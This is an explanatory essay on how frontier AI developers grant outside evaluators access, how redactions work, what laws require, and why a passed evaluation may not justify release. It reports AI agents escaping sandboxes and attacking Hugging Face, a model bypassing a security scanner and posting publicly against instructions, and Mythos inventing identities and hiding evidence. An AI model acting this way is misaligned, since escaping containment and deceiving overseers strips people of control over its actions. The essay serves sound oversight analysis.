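METR takes no money from AI companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, it is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including UK AISI. For a recent assessment of Anthropic, METR received free model access and used most of it to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Refusing payment protects METR from losing income when it criticises a company,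 but the company could still respond by refusing access next time.

Anthropic has taken a different approach with another of its evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or 20 times CAISI's annual budget. Charities and governments spend far less, which helps to explain why a developer would itself pay for the work.

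Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company called pooled or government funding better than its own arrangement. With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would distribute it, so an evaluator's next contract would not depend on the company it had just examined.

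Accenture's size gives it some protection, since one client is unlikely to provide much of its income. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and they will be more willing to adopt it if they believe the models are safe. That conflict would remain even if Anthropic paid Accenture nothing. Tom's Hardware mentions critics who compare the arrangement to conflicts of interest in accounting, where companies pay their own auditors, and who want governments to regulate AI instead.

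### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was developing three tiers of access for evaluators. The negotiations had been difficult. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposals, which called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

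| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly defined investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a first-tier evaluator, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterward. First-tier evaluators are in much the same position as OpenAI's testers were in 2025.

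METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six embedded employees have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR must keep the embedded team's work separate from the rest of its staff.

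Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides have defined in advance. METR may then describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This right is much stronger than the one in OpenAI's 2025 contracts, because Anthropic can't hide the fact that it withheld evidence.

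Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to continue the arrangement.

#### A verdict without most of its evidence

On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published an assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its staff had been at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

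According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

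Anthropic's policy looks for a doubling in the pace of its work that it can attribute to AI, which made a speed-up close to two a sensitive figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version of the same report. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. Using the private figures, METR found a speed-up of 1.97 by one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

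Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR was able to publish this criticism, along with an estimate the company might have preferred to keep private, so the ban on vetoes had a practical effect. But readers still can't check METR's reasoning against most of its best evidence. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

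METR takes no payment, has wide access with a few specified exceptions, and can publish its conclusions without permission, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluator and decides what to release.

### OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations and gave each a separate subject. The four include Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside them.

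| Assessor | Subject | Limits on scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | One large training run, within which METR sets its own priorities | Findings, with redactions |
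| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Work mainly intended for OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

Some of this access goes well beyond what outsiders usually get before a release. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, model checkpoints and records from its monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR's first project covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR will be able to test checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did. OpenAI has also preliminarily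 agreed to a second METR project, on its monitoring systems.

Goodfire is the least like an auditor. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to debug training and improve their models, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). He mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an independent judgement of them.

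#### Scope and redaction

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves each embedded employee and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

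Screening individuals is sensible when they will see a company's most valuable secrets. It also lets OpenAI reject someone who would be a difficult critic, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a rejection was meant to protect secrets or avoid criticism.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this category could be much wider than the predefined categories in Anthropic's agreement with METR. Apollo's terms usefully prevent OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, though OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo and Transluce can both explain publicly how redactions affected their work. *A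 Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as essential to the agreement.

Transluce also can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one of them. If it found that an internal model was more deceptive than the public ones, readers would not learn this from the report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management would know.

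#### What employees tell an evaluator

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The agreement calls this confirmation an attestation. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records. Without records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. The rule protects the company against rumours and honest mistakes, and written confirmation is better evidence than a casual remark. But it works poorly for things that leave no record, such as pressure from a manager to finish a safety test early, because OpenAI would have to confirm an accusation against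 itself before Apollo could report it.

The rules on who may speak to assessors add to the problem. According to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), OpenAI approves a list of employees for Apollo to talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be told before they have a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint about the company could easily decide to stay silent. METR's proposal for private interviews would avoid this, and Anthropic's arrangement is closer to that proposal than OpenAI's is.

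OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can use the attestation process to get statements about things they have learned informally.

### Altman's September pledge

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, saying that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The argument about the November agreements is mainly over whether OpenAI has kept this promise.

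Transluce writes that the access it has for its own project is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. From such messages, an assessor could learn what staff worry about when they aren't preparing an answer for an outsider.

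OpenAI argues in its defence that the most relevant access is not necessarily the widest. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, including those most important for checking safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, added that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Transluce's agreement partly supports that expectation, since both sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

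The time investigators are given also affects how much they can examine. When two METR employees and a third researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI, they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A team of six working for four months should be able to read much more itself, even with a restricted list of people to interview.

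Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz is more measured. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily agreed to serious work by credible organisations, but he concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He also points out that OpenAI's announcement does not mention the September promise.

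The critics are right on the narrow question, because an employee doesn't need permission to talk to most colleagues and normally has access to the company's messages. The agreements may still produce better evidence than a typical week of pre-release testing. If OpenAI had described its promise in September as a first phase, it would be reasonable to judge the agreements that way.

#### The dismissed researchers

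Before it announced the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors have the same access as employees, and not if the company hires them for a specific job.

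OpenAI's public answer on evaluators, given by Ahmad and Raila, is that the company is providing deep access and plans to extend it. NPR's report does not give the company's reason for dismissing the three safety researchers, and their later criticism of the company does not establish that it dismissed them for their views on evaluation.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Karl Koch (2026), who helps AI employees report wrongdoing, draws the stronger conclusion that the dismissals exposed the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Even if we don't know why OpenAI dismissed these three people, his argument has some force. Evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, and staff who think they might lose their jobs for being candid will say less.

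### The American request to test models first

Governments also compete over access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until American authorities had tested them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September 2026.

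A senior American official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that the government had followed the same policy with every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to Kelly's questions when he published, so the account relies on Politico's unnamed sources and the official's defence.

Kelly writes that AISI would not get access to the new models, but the request he describes was for a delay. A delay can still prevent pre-release testing. If the American review ends on the day of the launch, AISI cannot look for weaknesses until the public can already use the model. Kelly also reports that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

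AISI kept some access to American models. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release at the start of September, and it has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra in a simulated company network. But its access depends on goodwill, and the episode showed that another government could interrupt it without changing any law or breaking any contract.

Who gets access also affects the quality of testing. AISI has found many of the jailbreaks that led developers to strengthen their safeguards. The American government may have good reasons to inspect a model with strong hacking abilities before a foreign agency does. But if CAISI's review replaces AISI's instead of preceding it, the developer loses one of the most effective testers of its safeguards. The two institutes have tested models jointly before, so they could presumably do so again, and neither would have to wait for the other.

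### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's code of practice contains the most direct commitment to outside testing. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The AI Act behind the code is binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

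These exceptions leave the developer some discretion. It initially judges whether a new model resembles an older one and whether any available evaluator is good enough. It also still chooses the evaluator.

#### The American states

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties under both the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The California law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish such a framework and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that it used none.

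At the request of the governor of California, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they based on the principle of "trust but verify". In addition to disclosure, they recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators. A safe harbour would help evaluators that the developer had not chosen.

Illinois and New York were considering stricter bills at the time. According to Bommasani and colleagues, both would require developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. After amendments that brought it closer to California's law, New York's bill became the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

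An annual audit would mainly test whether a company follows its own rules. Developers now release several models a year, so an auditor might examine one model months after its launch and miss another that was replaced between audits. For outside reviews to inform release decisions, the law would have to require them before each release.

#### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising to strengthen their internal controls and to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers oversight by a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

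The accord's main addition is a public promise by six companies to accept outside assessment, which California's law does not require. The promise is open to broad interpretation. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it gave METR employee-like access and the freedom to publish without approval. OpenAI said its four agreements supported its commitments under the accord, but Transluce's access is much narrower than METR's, and its report can't cover internal models. If both arrangements satisfy the accord, its minimum requirements for access and publication are low.

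### Whether an evaluator can stop a release

No outside evaluator described here can stop a developer from releasing a model. METR, Apollo and Transluce have contracts for access and publication, while UK AISI and CAISI depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI could not verify the repaired safeguards, and it released GPT-6 Astra after seeing early results from UK AISI's supply-chain simulation. OpenAI did hold back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's internal tests.

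An evaluator can still make a release harder to justify by publishing a critical finding, disclosing that the developer refused it important access, or declining to endorse the developer's conclusion. These steps work best when the evaluator can publish before the launch. A report that appears months later may influence the next model, but customers will already be using the one it describes.

Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee has the authority to delay a launch. Transluce could therefore report a dangerous finding to people who can act on it, but could not require them to do so. Its pilot also isn't tied to any particular release.

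A developer could give evaluators more influence by promising in advance to stop if they reported a certain result. Anthropic has been moving away from binding promises of this kind. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of the company's scaling policy abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with examples of precautions the company had taken at its own expense, including delaying Claude Mythos. Those examples show that Anthropic is sometimes willing to wait, but not that METR could make it do so.

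Governments could create that power by law. The EU has gone furthest, because its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a company that refuses. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so an outside finding could contribute to such a demand. But the Act doesn't require companies to get the Commission's approval before each launch.

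In the United States, the debate is partly about how hard it should be for the government to intervene. Calvin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress because he thought it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for federal officials to block a model. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He was not convinced it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace.

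## Whether a passed evaluation justifies release

Until about 2025, developers often justified releasing a model by arguing that it could not do anything dangerous. In January of that year, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris's prediction that this argument would fail within a year. He was roughly right. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology that August, and GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity a year later. When a model has dangerous abilities, passing an evaluation can only mean that its safeguards held or that it behaved well during the tests.

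To get from "the model passed" to "the model is safe enough to release", a developer needs six premises:

1. The testers were at least as capable as real attackers.
2. The threats they tested are the ones that matter.
3. The system they tested is the one the developer releases.
4. The model behaves in use as it did under test.
5. The risk begins at release.
6. Conditions will not change much afterwards.

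Each premise is plausible, but the argument needs all six. Someone who was 90% sure of each premise, and treated them as independent, would be only about 53% sure that all six were true. The calculation is crude because the premises overlap and can be partly true. A false premise would make the test results a weaker reason to believe the model is safe, but it wouldn't make the model dangerous.

### 1. The testers were at least as capable as real attackers

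Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but when a model fails, the testers may not have found the right prompt, tool or training.

GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a hacking benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The first score therefore understated what the model could do by a factor of at least 14. A model may also learn during a task, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous job in testing could still pick up what it is missing while doing the job.

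For misuse, though, testers only need to find what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this, and testers have advantages over attackers, such as helpful-only models and permission to train the model further. These advantages disappear if attackers steal the weights, so whether testers can find everything attackers could depends on the developer's security as well as the testers' skill. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that security at the leading companies was far from good enough to stop a determined state.

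Attackers also outnumber testers. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no team can draw out a model's abilities or risks as thoroughly as the whole internet will after release. He recommends that developers set capability thresholds on the assumption that others will get further than their testers did. That is sensible, but nobody knows how large the margin should be, and GPT-4 Turbo would have needed a very large one.

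The premise is most credible for novices, whom a well-equipped team can probably outperform. A state has more money and expertise than most evaluators, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that it may have little reason to use them on a model that is no better than its own specialists. This is less reassuring once a model can do something those specialists can't, or can do their work much more cheaply.

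### 2. The threats tested are the ones that matter

Nobody can test for every harm, so developers choose a few. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI therefore tracked biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These priorities are reasonable because a mistake in any of these areas could cause very serious harm.

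The requirement that a risk be measurable is harder to defend, because lacking a good test for a danger doesn't make it smaller. In April 2025 OpenAI put long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards into a separate group of research categories, which did not yet meet its criteria. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they used hacking skills, which the company tracked. But nobody had told them to attack it, and the way they departed from their assigned task is closer to the dangers OpenAI was still learning to measure.

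There may also be threats that nobody has thought of, and evaluators would have no reason to write tests for them. Barnett and Thiergart suggest, for example, that a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological danger that human experts had missed.

Developers can reply that they add tests when new problems appear, as OpenAI has done. This works well for failures that start small, but adding a test afterwards is too late for a threat that could cause a catastrophe the first time.

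### 3. The tested system is the released one

Developers often strengthen safeguards in the last weeks before a launch, so the released system may well be safer than the one outsiders tested. There is less reason to assume that the model itself has become safer.

Good results on an early checkpoint may not apply to the final version, because a newer model from the same family can be less well behaved. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the newer model was less honest with users about what it had done and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission.

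Safeguards can also change in ways that outsiders can't check, as happened with GPT-5.5. But the premise that the released system matches the tested one is probably the easiest to establish, since a short second round of tests on the launch configuration would mostly settle it.

### 4. The model behaves in use as it did under test

In mid-2026 OpenAI gave some employees access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

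In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service its staff use, but the benchmark's instructions were for participants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in, and then posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. In another case, a security scanner blocked a login credential, and the model got the credential past the scanner, openly stating that this was its aim.

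OpenAI had designed the tests for models that gave up sooner, so they missed these failures. The model wasn't hiding anything from its testers in either case.

Evaluation awareness could make such gaps worse, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could use it to appear harmless until release. Barnett and Thiergart add that a test that tempts a model to misbehave can show that the model is misaligned, but not that it is aligned.

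OpenAI, however, has evidence that tests can predict behaviour if they resemble the real work closely enough. It built new tests from past failures and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in production. It also found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra through internal testing, before the public could use it.

This evidence supports the narrower premise that a model will behave much as it did in the tests when its work is similar. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, added that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents working together. A pass on hour-long tasks is weak evidence about work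 that continues for a week, so it would help if every published pass stated how long the tasks lasted, which tools the model had and how many agents took part.

### 5. The risk begins at release

There are good reasons to treat release as the main source of risk. Before release, a limited number of known people use the model, often on isolated computer systems, and the developer can switch it off. Afterwards, millions of people, including criminals, may have access.

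OpenAI's rules reflected this view. Its 2025 framework required models with High capability to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. Its May 2026 governance framework applied its risk processes to models deployed externally, but to internal use only where a model might get around human oversight.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that a model could cause harm before its public release: employees could misuse it, someone could steal it, or it could take harmful actions by itself.

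#### Harm during testing

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, acting on their own, escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the model responsible was unreleased and separate from Astra. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations.

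Even a perfect test of the final checkpoint at launch could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the model attacked while OpenAI was still evaluating it.

Outside evaluators can have the same problem. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get its actions approved, and then tried to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour. The AI Security Institute has since investigated why Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, and in October it described changes to the security of its evaluations.

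Capability tests usually run with safeguards off and often involve hacking, so they can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. More testing increases this risk unless testers also improve containment.

#### The pauses and the second escape

OpenAI responded by pausing work and repairing its systems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company at first stopped models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools.

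Better containment alone may not be enough to make the premise hold. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out. But on 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error in DNS, the internet's address system, to get limited access to the outside. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

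Containment had failed again, but this time the monitoring worked. A developer can still argue that the risk before release is small, but it has to support this with evidence about its containment and monitoring, which a test of the finished model can't provide.

### 6. Conditions will not change much afterwards

A model can become more capable after release even if nobody changes its weights. In 2024 the AI Security Institute proposed further tests when a developer connects a model to new tools, lets it handle longer inputs or allows customers to train it. It also recommended new tests when outsiders develop something that brings out new abilities, such as better software for running agents.

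Cheaper computing could have a similar effect, since an attacker might then be able to afford longer runs than the testers could.

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can handle changes after an evaluation fairly well. It can test a new tool before adding it, update its classifiers and withdraw the model if necessary. It has less control over what outsiders invent, but it can still respond to those inventions.

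With open weights, the developer can do almost none of this. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal was effective, but further training could undo it. An open-weight model should have a larger safety margin at release, because a later test may find a problem that nobody can repair.

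### What developers rely on besides tests

Developers can reasonably object that they don't make the argument the six premises describe. In its July account of the long-running model, OpenAI acknowledged that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and said that testing has to be combined with limited release, close monitoring, and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier version. In its November description of its safety process, OpenAI added that several layers of protection make it less dependent on any one of them.

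This is a much stronger position than relying on tests alone, and some evidence supports it. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its newer monitoring in place. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The replay's weakness is that OpenAI built the system after learning what the agents had done. The September escape is better evidence because it was new and the monitoring still caught it quickly.

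This argument depends heavily on how quickly a model can be stopped. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. An attack could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone meets these targets. Stopping the model within an hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, but the long-running model needed only about an hour to escape its sandbox.

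Some harms also can't be reversed once the developer notices them. OpenAI quickly closed the model's unauthorised post on GitHub, but other participants had already seen the training method in it, and six later record-setting entries credited the post. This leak was harmless and even useful, but if the post had contained instructions for a weapon, OpenAI couldn't have recalled those either.

The layers therefore protect best against harm that develops over many hours and leaves evidence the developer can see, and less well against a single dangerous answer or a very fast attack. They also need outside testing, which the monitoring of customers has almost never had. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, so a company under commercial pressure would have a reason to cut it back.

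### Proposals to start earlier

A test at launch comes too late to prevent some harms, so developers and governments have proposed examining training, internal use and the company as a whole.

#### Safety cases during training

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed building towards safety cases for training, before a finished model exists.

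The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning. Under these guidelines, developers should check training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and stop training when set limits are reached. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and automatically pause a run if monitoring finds serious misbehaviour. According to Mowshowitz, the guidelines also provide for written dissents and for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

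A safety case would address much of what went wrong in July, because the developer would have to show before a run began that its containment was adequate. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so a good case for training would not prove that the resulting model was safe to use.

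Mowshowitz would welcome full implementation but doubts that it would be enough for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his objections is that a list of known risks may be incomplete. Another is that he found no rule counting a blocked attempt at misbehaviour as an incident. Such a rule would be easy to add and worth adding, because a blocked attempt shows what a model is inclined to do before anyone gets hurt.

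Testing during training also depends on warning signs appearing early enough. Barnett and Thiergart explain that developers look for lesser abilities that should appear before dangerous ones, and hope the gap between them is long enough to act in. Suppose a developer tests every four weeks. If the warning sign appears in week five and the dangerous ability in week seven, the test in week eight will find both. More frequent tests would help in this case, but not if both abilities appeared together.

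Another weakness is that the developer both writes and approves the safety case. OpenAI intends its outside assessments to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine in its pilot: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The first and third claims concern events during training and internal use, which a launch test can't observe.

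Apollo Research argues that specialists could study the training of several companies' models and build expertise that each company has little commercial reason to develop. It acknowledges that this works only if such assessments become normal practice. Even then, a model whose records show no subversion might have concealed it or not yet had a good opportunity.

#### Government guidance on development

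The AI Security Institute's October 2026 proposals also concern how companies develop AI. They describe the technical practices the institute considers most urgent and how it plans to develop them with industry. This is an important change of emphasis for a body best known for testing models shortly before release. But these practices can only make an accident less likely, and a company could follow all of them and still train a dangerous model.

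American agencies published more specific guidance four days later. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Under these practices, companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their containment. They should also assess the risks of each training run or evaluation beforehand, and start only when their leaders are satisfied.

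The guidance covers near misses as well as incidents, which partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint about blocked attempts. But it considers an agent that follows an attacker's planted instructions to have been instructed, so this behavior alone doesn't count as the kind of incident it defines. Being ready for an incident limits the damage but doesn't show that the model is safe, and the company's own leaders still decide when to start.

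#### Assessing the company instead of the model

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whole companies and was not tied to any release. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means and motive to do this, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity.

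METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months. The attack on Hugging Face came about four months after the assessment ended. METR had not predicted that incident, but it had identified internal agents as a danger while most formal rules still focused on release.

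METR disclosed serious limits to the pilot. Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, and companies could remove private information from the report. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, partly to protect its relationship with the companies. It nevertheless stands by those conclusions.

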